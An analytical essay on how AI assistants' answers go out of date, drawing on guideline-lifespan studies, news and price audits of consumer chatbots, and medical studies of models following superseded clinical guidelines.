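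*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,182 individual recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. A living guideline is one that its publisher monitors continuously and updates piece by piece. Between March 2020 and August 2022, the median recommendation lasted 739 days. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days and advice on other treatments 775. An earlier analysis of whole NICE guidelines, which McFarlane and colleagues cite, found a median lifespan of 60 months.

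A half-life fits these data badly. A quarter of the recommendations had expired after 332 days, half after 739 and three quarters after 781. So about a quarter of them expired within a span of six weeks, roughly two years after publication. This is probably because NICE withdrew or merged whole guidelines at once, which McFarlane and colleagues count as a major change. With a constant hazard and the same median, three quarters would have expired only after 1,478 days. The overall rate was 0.00155 updates or withdrawals per recommendation per day. Dividing ln 2 by that rate, which assumes a constant hazard, gives a half-life of 448 days, almost ten months shorter than the observed median.

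Not all of these events changed the advice, because McFarlane and colleagues also count minor updates, such as new hyperlinks and clearer wording. Similarly, *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which only 3% to 9% of updated reviews from Cochrane, a large publisher of systematic reviews, changed their results and conclusions.

Studies also measure from different starting points to different endpoints. McFarlane and colleagues count from publication until NICE publishes the update, on average 29 days after the first sign that one might be needed. The plan for another study, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, counts from the original literature search until the first important new reference appears. The starting point matters because *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between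 a review's last search and its publication. At a half-life of 5.5 years, new evidence would make about 8% of reviews outdated in that time. A language model that learns a review's conclusion on the day it appears may therefore learn something already out of date.

### An invented set of 100 questions

Suppose users ask an assistant 100 questions. Sixty of the answers never change, 25 have a half-life of four years, and 15 have a half-life of one year. The model has no access to search, and all its answers were correct as of its cutoff. In a group with a half-life of h years, the expected number of stale answers t years after the cutoff is the number of questions multiplied by 1 − 2^(−t/h).

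| Half-life | Questions | Stale after 18 months | Stale after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (timeless) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 25 | 25 × (1 − 2^(−1.5/4)) = 5.7 | 25 × (1 − 2^(−2.5/4)) = 8.8 |
| 1 year | 15 | 15 × (1 − 2^(−1.5/1)) = 9.7 | 15 × (1 − 2^(−2.5/1)) = 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 15.4 | 21.1 |

About 15 answers are stale after 18 months and about 21 after 30 months. If a model's knowledge is four months old at release, it will be 18 months old after 14 months of use. The 15 questions with the shortest half-life account for almost two thirds of the answers that are stale at 18 months.

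The number of stale answers grows more slowly over time because the facts that change fastest have mostly changed already. The first year adds 11.5 stale answers, and the year between months 18 and 30 adds 5.7. Fitting a single half-life to the total at 18 months gives 6.2 years, which predicts 67 stale answers after ten years. The actual number would be 36, and it can never exceed 40 because 60 of the 100 answers don't change.

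These totals are averages. If the facts expire independently, chance would typically move the 18-month total by about three in either direction. The total varies much more when facts change together. For example, if the 15 one-year questions were all about tax figures that change every January, all 15 would be stale after 18 months, and the total would be 21 instead of the average of 15.

The model also probably did not know every answer at its cutoff. If it knew 70% of the answers in each group, the expected number of stale answers after 18 months would be about 11. Most of its other errors would be answers that were already wrong at the cutoff, and the half-life formula cannot predict their number.

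The share of stale answers depends on both the half-lives of the facts and the mix of questions. Suppose users of a news assistant ask 30 timeless questions, 30 with a half-life of four years and 40 with a half-life of one year. After 18 months, the model would give about 33 stale answers in 100. If students instead asked the same model 90 timeless questions, 8 with a half-life of four years and 2 with a half-life of one year, it would give about 3. Covariate shift, here a change in the mix of questions, can therefore change the share of stale answers without making any fact expire.

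For the same reason, the average entry in a database is a poor guide to what users will see. According to Shrinivasan and Razniewski, Wikidata holds over a million chemical compounds and nearly three million groups of organisms, almost all of them stable. Probably few people ask an assistant about most of these. People may also ask about a fact more often just after it changes, as when a new law takes effect, which would push the share of stale answers above the formula's estimate. An operator needs a sample of its own users' questions, with each question counted as often as users ask it.

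## Public assistants asked about recently changed prices, rules and offices

The model tested on the invented set of 100 questions could not search the web, but many people use assistants that can search before they answer, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Two audits tested the public versions of such assistants. One used news questions in 14 languages, and the other used 50 questions in German and English, mostly about prices, rules, officeholders and products that had recently changed.

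### News questions in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran the news audit with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked every question in a new chat, first requesting that the assistant use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

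Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without seeing which assistant had produced them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. They found that 20% of the answers had at least one significant inaccuracy, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. That figure includes misquotations. The table uses the published counts for factual accuracy alone, and the remainder is the few answers that journalists could not rate.

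| Assistant | Answers | Significant inaccuracy | Minor inaccuracy | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 20% | 32% | 47% |
| Copilot | 675 | 18% | 27% | 53% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 16% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemini | 675 | 14% | 36% | 48% |
| All four | 2,709 | 17% | 31% | 50% |

The audit's best-known figure is higher, at 45% of all answers, but it counts significant problems of any kind. Gemini had such problems in 76% of its answers, though most concerned missing or wrong sources, and it made the fewest significant factual errors.

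None of these figures gives the share of outdated answers. In announcing the results, the EBU (2025) described the 20% as including both hallucinated details and outdated information. The full report calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but does not count the cases.

Its examples include answers that named former officeholders as current ones. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT in Swedish and Copilot and Gemini in Dutch all named Francis as the current pope. Copilot also gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg was secretary general of NATO, although both had left those posts. Gemini gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT the name of a former justice minister. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked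 who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

Sometimes the assistants wrote a whole answer as if it were an earlier date. Gemini and ChatGPT described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, months after he had taken office. The White House page that Gemini cited had the correct information.

The design probably affected the error rate in both directions. The organisers had to fix the questions well in advance, so the set contained fewer developing stories, which are hard for assistants. For example, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. On the other hand, few ordinary users ask an assistant to favour one broadcaster, and the request may have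 steered it towards that broadcaster's older pages. The journalists who rated the answers also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience. Hiding the assistants' names prevented them from favouring any of the four, but they could still judge all four strictly. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which guards against unfounded complaints but not against errors they missed.

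### Repeat tests

The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier, in December 2024. Between the two tests, the share of assistants' answers in the BBC's samples with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 to 25% of 237. Chance alone could produce such a difference in samples of this size. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first test and free versions in the second. Much of the fall came from Gemini, whose rate dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

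The EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to Deutsche Welle's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still used the October 2025 results. It also cited a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% in the previous year's edition.

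Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, repeated the study on a smaller scale and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska reports in *How artificial intelligence misrepresents the news. PBC analysis* (2026) that the company put 60 queries to each of three assistants and found serious accuracy problems in 19% of answers. The total is close to the EBU's 20%, but the assistants differed much more. Perplexity had serious problems in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 17% and ChatGPT in 32%.

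*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is named for the way answers changed from one day to the next. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the report, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right. But on 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several assistants gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

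Full Fact also found that several assistants gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current in some of their answers. Gemini also miscalculated the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, because it subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August. An audit that records only right and wrong answers would not distinguish this miscalculation from the outdated allowance, which was once correct.

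### Fifty questions in German and English

*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, an article on Search Engine World, a trade site for marketers, mainly covers outdated prices and rules. In early July 2026, its author put 50 questions to 15 assistants in their default consumer settings, once in German and once in English. For 44 of the questions, the correct answer had recently changed. These covered people and offices (12), rules and laws (10), prices and official amounts (6), discontinued things (6), new things (5) and one-off events (5). The other six were controls, whose answers could have changed but had not.

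One question was about the Deutschlandticket, a monthly pass for local and regional public transport in Germany. According to Search Engine World, the pass cost €49 in 2024, €58 in 2025 and €63 in 2026. The assistant from the French company Mistral replied that it costs €49 a month "in 2026", a price that was 18 months old.

The tax on restaurant meals was harder because the rate had gone down, up and down again. The reduced rate of 7% gave way to the standard 19% after the end of 2023, then returned on 1 January 2026, according to Search Engine World. Google's chat-based search, AI Mode, replied in German that the reduced rate had expired at the end of 2023. ChatGPT gave 7% in German and 19% in English.

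An assistant can answer this question correctly without any information about the 2026 law, because the rate was also 7% in 2023. A model whose training text ends that year could give the right rate, while one trained on text up to 2025 would give the outdated 19%. A newer cutoff can therefore make an answer worse when a rule returns to an earlier state. An auditor could check for this by also asking when the current rate took effect.

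Some outdated answers included a current date. Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, wrote in German that the iPhone 16 was Apple's current series as of July 2026, although Apple had released the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Its English answer on the same day was correct. ChatGPT gave 2.5% as the average supplementary premium for German public health insurance in 2026, but the rate had been 2.9% since 1 January. A user who judges freshness by the date would have trusted both outdated answers.

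Search Engine World counted 242 outdated or wrong answers among 1,500 and reported an error rate of 16%. However, 180 of those answers were to control questions, which don't test whether an assistant has missed a change. The error rate is 18% for the 1,320 answers about changed facts. The table shows both rates for each assistant. The last column divides each assistant's errors by 88, the number of answers it gave about changed facts.

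| Assistant | Outdated or wrong, of 100 answers | Share of answers on changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0% |
| Meta AI, DeepSeek | 3 each | 3% |
| Grok, Kimi, Manus | 7 each | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen | 10 | 11% |
| Gemini | 16 | 18% |
| Google AI Mode | 20 | 23% |
| Perplexity, Sakana | 21 each | 24% |
| Mistral | 30 | 34% |
| ERNIE | 37 | 42% |
| Copilot | 52 | 59% |

Error rates varied widely around the average. Copilot, ERNIE and Mistral produced almost half of all the errors, while Qwen, the median of the 15 assistants, got 11% of the changed facts wrong. Error rates also varied by question. Ten of the 15 assistants got the current version of Android wrong in German, and eight got it wrong in English.

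Some of the 242 errors were not outdated answers, despite the article's title. Perplexity gave Germany's basic tax allowance as €12,816, but it was €12,348 in 2026 and €12,096 in 2025. Search Engine World could not match Perplexity's figure to anything, so it looks made up. The article does not count such answers separately from outdated ones, so the true rate of outdated answers must be somewhat below 18%.

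One person chose the questions, set the correct answers and scored the replies. The author describes the counts as directional. A mistake in the answer key would count against every assistant that got the fact right. Each assistant answered most questions only once per language, and Full Fact's results suggest some answers would have differed a day later. The author repeated part of the English set to check whether the answers were stable but reports the outcome only for Claude, which again made no errors.

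The evidence that the problem exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the assistants rank. ChatGPT did much better than Perplexity here and much worse in the Polish study. Claude had a clean record in early July but gave Full Fact the old asylum allowance later in the summer.

The author selected facts that had changed, so the 18% estimates the chance of an error once a change has occurred, not the share of all answers that are stale. In the invented set of 100 questions, about 15 answers had changed after 18 months, and a model without search would miss all of them. An assistant with search that missed 18% of them would give about three stale answers. That estimate assumes the changes are as hard to find as those in the July test, which included some very recent ones.

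### Missed changes and invented changes

The six control questions tested for the opposite error, in which an assistant reports a change that never happened. They covered the US federal minimum wage, the general speed limit on German motorways, Germany's standard VAT rate, president and broadcasting fee, and the host city of the 2028 Olympics. Search Engine World found no invented change in 195 answers. Putting six questions to 15 assistants in two languages gives 180 answers, so the other 15 probably come from the repeated run.

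Assistants had little reason to get five of these facts wrong. The minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 since 2009, so old and new pages give the same figure. The broadcasting fee was harder, because a commission had recommended raising it from €18.36 to €18.94 and the German press had discussed the proposal widely. All 15 assistants gave €18.36, which was still the fee in force.

How much the zero can prove depends on how alike the assistants are. If the 195 answers were independent trials, a true rate of invented changes above 1.5% would be unlikely, since at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5%. But there were only six questions. If all the assistants tended to succeed or fail together on a question, the test would amount to six trials, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of

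1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

The right limit lies between these two figures. There were also more chances to miss a change than to invent one, with 242 errors in 1,320 chances for missed changes and none in 195 for invented ones.

One would still expect models trained on old text to miss real changes more often than they invent false ones. An assistant that always repeats the last value in its training text will miss every real change but never invent one, so it will answer every control question correctly. Copilot also answered all the controls correctly, which shows how little a perfect score on them can reveal. Search Engine World points out that an auditor who had asked only the six control questions would have found no errors in any of the 15 systems.

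Examples from the broadcasters contradict Search Engine World's further conclusion that consumer assistants do not invent new information. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues errors from the news audit, records ChatGPT telling the BBC that farmers in Shropshire and parts of Dorset had to keep poultry indoors. No such order applied in Shropshire at the time. ChatGPT also referred the Canadian broadcaster CBC to a set of European Union enlargement goals for 2040 that does not exist. Both errors were in details the broadcasters had not asked for. The BBC had asked whether to worry about bird flu, and CBC had asked whether Türkiye is in the EU. Most questions in the July test called for a single name or number, which leaves less room for such additions.

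### Old values after a web search

Search Engine World attributes the differences between assistants to search, reporting that those that visibly searched on every question stayed current and those that relied on stored knowledge did not. Its own results don't fit this explanation well, since Copilot visibly ran searches and did worst, and Google AI Mode and Perplexity, both built around web search, got more than a fifth of the changed facts wrong. The assistants also use different underlying models, so a fair test of search would compare the same assistant with search on and off.

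An assistant may search for some questions and not for others, and deciding when to search is a separate problem. Gemini's answer about Pope Francis seems to have come from the model's weights alone, since it cited no page and advised the user to look on the website of NOS, the Dutch broadcaster.

But an assistant can also find the current answer and fail to use it. When ChatGPT named Francis as pope, it cited a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle that contained the correct information, according to the EBU's toolkit. The model probably relied on its stored answer instead of the page. Copilot's answer to the same question cited a Wikipedia article for both Francis's papacy and the date of his death, so Copilot had at least one new fact available but did not conclude that he was no longer pope.

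In other cases the assistant repeated its source accurately, but the source was old. Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It cited a CBC article from 2023, but by 2025 the alliance had 32 members, including Sweden. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. News articles stay online after they go out of date, and a sentence in the present tense doesn't show its age, so the assistant has to check the publication date. An old price list or guide to tax rates can cause the same error.

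Search results can also mix old and new documents, which researchers have studied in controlled tests. Yle's journalists observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account, which was especially misleading for developing stories.

The news audit gives a rough idea of how often errors occur when the assistant has a source. In 288 of the 464 answers with a significant factual error (62%), journalists found that the assistant had also cited their own organisation's content and misrepresented it. This figure covers errors of every kind, and an old article that the assistant copied correctly might not count as a misrepresentation.

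Search also seems to have made assistants more willing to answer. In the news audit they declined 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The EBU and BBC cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which the share of questions chatbots did not answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted live web search. An assistant that once declined a question about recent events may now answer it with whatever the search returns, including an outdated price.

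## Medical answers after the evidence or the guideline changes

On 29 March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Five days later, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues began testing GPT-4 on five invented cases, each written so that the two editions lead to different advice (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). OpenAI could not plausibly have trained the model on the new guideline by then.

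| Patient | 2015 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14 with significant liver scarring but no cirrhosis | Treats adults only, and only for cirrhosis | Treat |
| Man of 36 with a raised liver enzyme and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre | Treats above 20,000 units | Treats above 2,000 units |
| Pregnant woman in an area without tests for viral DNA | No recommendation | Consider the drug tenofovir to protect the child |
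| Man of 46 with osteoporosis and impaired kidneys | Entecavir, or less tenofovir | Entecavir, or a newer form of tenofovir |
| Woman of 52 without access to a laboratory DNA test | No recommended alternative | A rapid test at the place of care |

GPT-4 answered each case first from its weights and then with the complete 2024 WHO guideline attached as a file. The questions named the guideline but not its year. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the 2024 edition. On average, they found agreement in 51% of the answers without the file (corresponding to 18 of 35 judgements) and 91% with it (32 of 35).

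The physicians did not score the answers against the 2015 edition, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 49% were outdated. Siepmann and colleagues write that GPT-4 mostly followed the older guideline when it had no file, but they give no figure. Some of the agreement with the new edition may be luck, because two of the questions ask only whether to treat the patient, and entecavir is a correct choice for the fourth patient under both editions. The physicians agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-4 also gave its second answer in the same chat as its first, so the first may have influenced it. The study shows that an attached guideline can correct outdated advice, but it covers only five cases, one disease and a model that is now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often current models need the correction.

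### Cochrane verdicts that changed

A much larger test uses systematic reviews from Cochrane, which updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts that Cochrane published between 2000 and January 2024. They had a language model turn each abstract into a question and label the verdict "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-verdict pairs. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these. Those 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked its labels by hand.

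One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011, Cochrane reviewers called for larger and better studies. In 2019, they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small. The verdict moved from "not enough information" to "supported". The verdict changed for a third of the questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once. Vladika and colleagues cite earlier research in which the conclusions of 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews changed over time.

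Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents, and scored each answer against both the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one. The models gave the outdated verdict for 32.0% to 40.6% of the questions. Vladika and colleagues conclude from this that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

However, a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one a third of the time. Over 512 questions, its rate would usually fall between about 29% and 37%. Only GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek V3 are clearly above that range.

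A model's preference for one verdict can also distort the result. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the questions (46%) and the latest verdict for 160 (31%), so a model that always gave this answer would match more outdated verdicts than latest ones without using any information from the reviews. A model that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the outdated verdicts and 43% of the latest, so it would appear up to date.

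Average recall, the share of correct answers within each verdict averaged over the three verdicts, removes this distortion. A model that guesses without using the question scores 33.3% on average, whichever verdict it favours.

| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | Average recall, outdated verdicts | Average recall, latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
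| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The eight models average 37.6% on the outdated verdicts and 35.1% on the latest, and six of them do better on the outdated ones. This is a slight lean towards old conclusions, but a difference of a few points for a single model could be chance, and the eight results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions. The models' poor performance on both sets of verdicts is a clearer finding.

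The models' explanations are better evidence that some answers were outdated. When asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of a severe bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. By 2023, the reviewers had changed their verdict to "not enough information". When asked whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". Vladika and colleagues describe this answer as incorrect and outdated, but it matched neither the 2006 review, which had found too little evidence, nor the 2019 review, which supported the treatment.

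### Old findings in the training text

Vladika and colleagues place the models' cutoffs in 2023, and most of the latest verdicts in MedChangeQA date from before that year. In those cases the newer review was already available when the developers collected their data, so the cutoff cannot explain an outdated answer.

Vladika and colleagues suggest that the makeup of the training text may partly explain the outdated answers. They searched for the title of every review in MedRevQA in Dolma, the publicly available training collection for OLMo 2. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily with the year of publication, because older reviews have had longer to spread through websites and later studies. The training text therefore contains an old conclusion more often than the one that replaced it. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem with old copies of Wikipedia pages, but here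 the old text is mostly other people's discussion of a review.

OLMo 2 itself fits this explanation poorly. It had the smallest share of outdated verdicts among the eight models, and it scored almost equally on the old and new verdicts. The mention counts show how old findings could dominate, but testing whether they do would require training models on different proportions of old and new reviews. Vladika and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 may have done better on the latest verdicts because its developer used better data or gave recent text more weight, but Meta does not publish enough detail to confirm this.

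Further training on medical papers did not solve the problem either. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which received such training, both did better on the outdated verdicts than on the latest ones. They mentioned Cochrane in 2,344 and 2,067 of their 16,501 answers on the full dataset, compared with two answers from GPT-4o. An answer that names a Cochrane review may seem reliable even when Cochrane has since replaced that edition.

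### Newer models and older guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test that separates outdated answers from other errors more clearly. They traced successive editions of clinical guidelines and used language models to find and check 721 differences between a current edition and an older one. Each difference became a multiple-choice question with five options: one that matches the current guideline, one that matches the older guideline, two that are plausible but match neither, and "I don't know".

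GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the two invented ones 2.9%. Most of the remaining answers were ones the researchers could not use. When GPT-5 chose one of the three wrong recommendations, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picks. Across all 14 models, this share ranged from 55% to 85%, well above chance. The wording may explain part of the difference, since a language model wrote the invented options and they may be easier to reject than a recommendation that doctors once followed.

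An earlier dataset cannot separate the errors this way. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with "pseudo-outdated" versions invented to resemble real changes. A model that chooses one of these may have chosen advice that no guideline ever gave.

Accuracy fell gradually as the date of the current guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's cutoff. Like Vladika and colleagues, Guan and colleagues explain this by saying that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. But when they changed the year in the question to that of the older edition, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The larger amount of old text explains why the models did better on topics with older current guidelines, but not why they knew the newest edition best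 within a topic. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose historical knowledge during training.

The models also had trouble telling which years a recommendation applied to. Guan and colleagues took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each one was correct. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. In 78%, its answers changed back and forth without a clear pattern. Every question in the main test named the guideline's year, which patients and doctors may not do, so the rate of outdated answers in ordinary use may not be 15%.

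### Models that have the new guideline

GPT-4 did much better on hepatitis B with the new guideline attached, but even current models do not always update a recommendation fully when given new evidence. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,709 revised recommendations from successive guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an updated one. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important change.

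GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised 98.0% of the revisions. Its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and complete in 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in more detail, recognised 90.8% of the revisions, and its answers were clinically correct in 80.2% of cases and complete in 58.5%.

Most of the incomplete answers had problems other than outdated advice, such as leaving out a condition or applying the advice to the wrong group of patients. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed old and new advice. Outdated content was most common where the new guideline changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or extended it to more patients (10.6%), and least common where it added new advice (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to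 4.3% but hardly changed the share of complete answers.

GPT-5 had also helped build the dataset, so its mistakes there could affect the grading. As a check, two clinicians assessed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged 144 answers incomplete, and 61 of those clinically incorrect. Only one complete answer was clinically incorrect.

A system that has to find the guideline itself can make further errors. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions based on 13 recent American Academy of Neurology guidelines. They asked each of nine systems every question four times, and neurologists graded the answers.

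| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with the 13 guidelines | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% |

The middle row is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because the system searched only the guidelines that supplied the questions. The web search system had to choose among documents from across the web and also used a different model, so the difference between the last two rows is not due to the source of documents alone.

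Some errors came from mixing guideline versions. One answer about how to establish brain death relied on a 2010 protocol that no longer matches the academy's guidance. Another combined contradictory guidelines on examining patients with a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart. A third repeated an outdated passage about dose thresholds from a retrieved document. Masanneck and colleagues give these as examples but do not count each type of error, so their study does not show what share of the wrong answers was outdated.

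Search tools gave mixed results in the test by Guan and colleagues too. In a separate run, one set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the system retrieved both the right guideline and documents that conflicted with it, and answered incorrectly.

Other systems have handled several versions of a guideline correctly. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes a tool built on Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user supplies. The tool identified that a 2023 guideline had replaced the scheme for grouping patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and it used the new scheme for a sample patient. The choice was fairly easy because the answer cited the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, which all put the patient in the same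 group.

### Evidence that is newer than the guideline

Retrieving the current guideline does not help if the guideline is out of date. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested whether models could find out what had changed before the experts published a revision. In August 2025, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both with web search, to propose an update to a 2021 German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The official revision appeared in October 2025.

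Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the revision. With partial matches counted as half, o4-mini-high anticipated 40% of them and Gemini 36.7%. A third clinician, who did not know which model had written which proposal, scored them at 38.3% and 35%. The models did best on disease classification and new drugs for relapsed patients, where large trials and approvals attract attention. They missed all four changes to radiotherapy. One disease and two models are too few to establish a general rate. The task also required the models to predict the committee's judgement as well as find the evidence.

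The models also proposed changes that the committee did not make. They described drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries. They predicted that a newer drug combination would completely replace the established chemotherapy, but the committee listed the combination as one option. Consumer assistants invented no changes in the July 2026 test of prices and rules, but each control question in that test asked for a single fact. A request to update a whole guideline gives a model many more opportunities to overstate a new result. o4-mini-high also cited 12 studies that do not exist.

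### Drug advice and possible harm

Advice about medicines can become dangerous when a regulator adds a warning, withdraws a drug or changes a dose. Several studies test chatbots on drug questions, but their scores do not separate outdated advice from other errors.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared ChatGPT-3.5 with physicians on 70 queries that healthcare professionals had sent to a German drug information centre between June and October 2023. All three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated cutoff was September 2021, so some errors could have been outdated answers, but the comparison does not show how many. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, a review of research on medication advice, warns that models without continuously updated databases may give outdated guidance. As evidence of general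 inaccuracy, it cites a test in which the models assessed the safety of non-prescription medicines and supplements for patients with kidney disease. ChatGPT-4 agreed with an established drug reference in 81.4% of its assessments, and ChatGPT-3.5 in 64.5%.

Omissions may be a bigger problem than false statements. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that the median Copilot answer contained 61.1% of the relevant information and the median Gemini answer 73.8%. The information they did give was highly accurate. Both chatbots omitted the most when asked about precautions to take with the drug. If an answer omits a recent warning, its completeness score will be lower, but the score won't show that the warning was new.

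Training text may contribute to such gaps. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose names a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, while the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration does not have this imbalance. A newly added warning would probably be especially rare in training text, since it concerns safety and has had little time to spread.

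Zeng and colleagues come closest to measuring how models answer questions about changed doses, with a dataset that includes 152 revisions to a dose or schedule. Across the 12 types of revision, between 41.1% and 72.0% of Qwen3-4B's answers were complete, but the differences between types could largely be chance. The dataset covers only guidelines, and Zeng and colleagues leave safety notices and other regulatory decisions to future work.

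The possible harm depends on what changed. Under the old hepatitis B thresholds, the 36-year-old man would go without treatment that the WHO now recommends, and the pregnant woman would not hear about a drug that could protect her child from infection. An outdated dose could be too high or too low. In the neurology study, one model correctly identified valproate as the epilepsy drug most likely to cause birth defects, but gave outdated information about folic acid, a supplement doctors recommend around pregnancy.

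In the most serious neurology example, one model gave 32°C as the minimum body temperature for assessing brain death, but the correct figure is 36°C. Cold can suppress brain function, so an assessment at the lower temperature could make a living patient appear dead. Masanneck and colleagues group this error with invented or confused thresholds, so it may not be an outdated answer.

Siepmann and colleagues used invented patients, and Masanneck and colleagues graded answers that nobody used in treatment, so both studies measure potential harm and cannot show whether outdated advice has injured anyone. To find that out, researchers would need records of what an assistant told a doctor or patient, what that person did next and how the patient fared.

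## Legal answers after a law is amended or a ruling overturned

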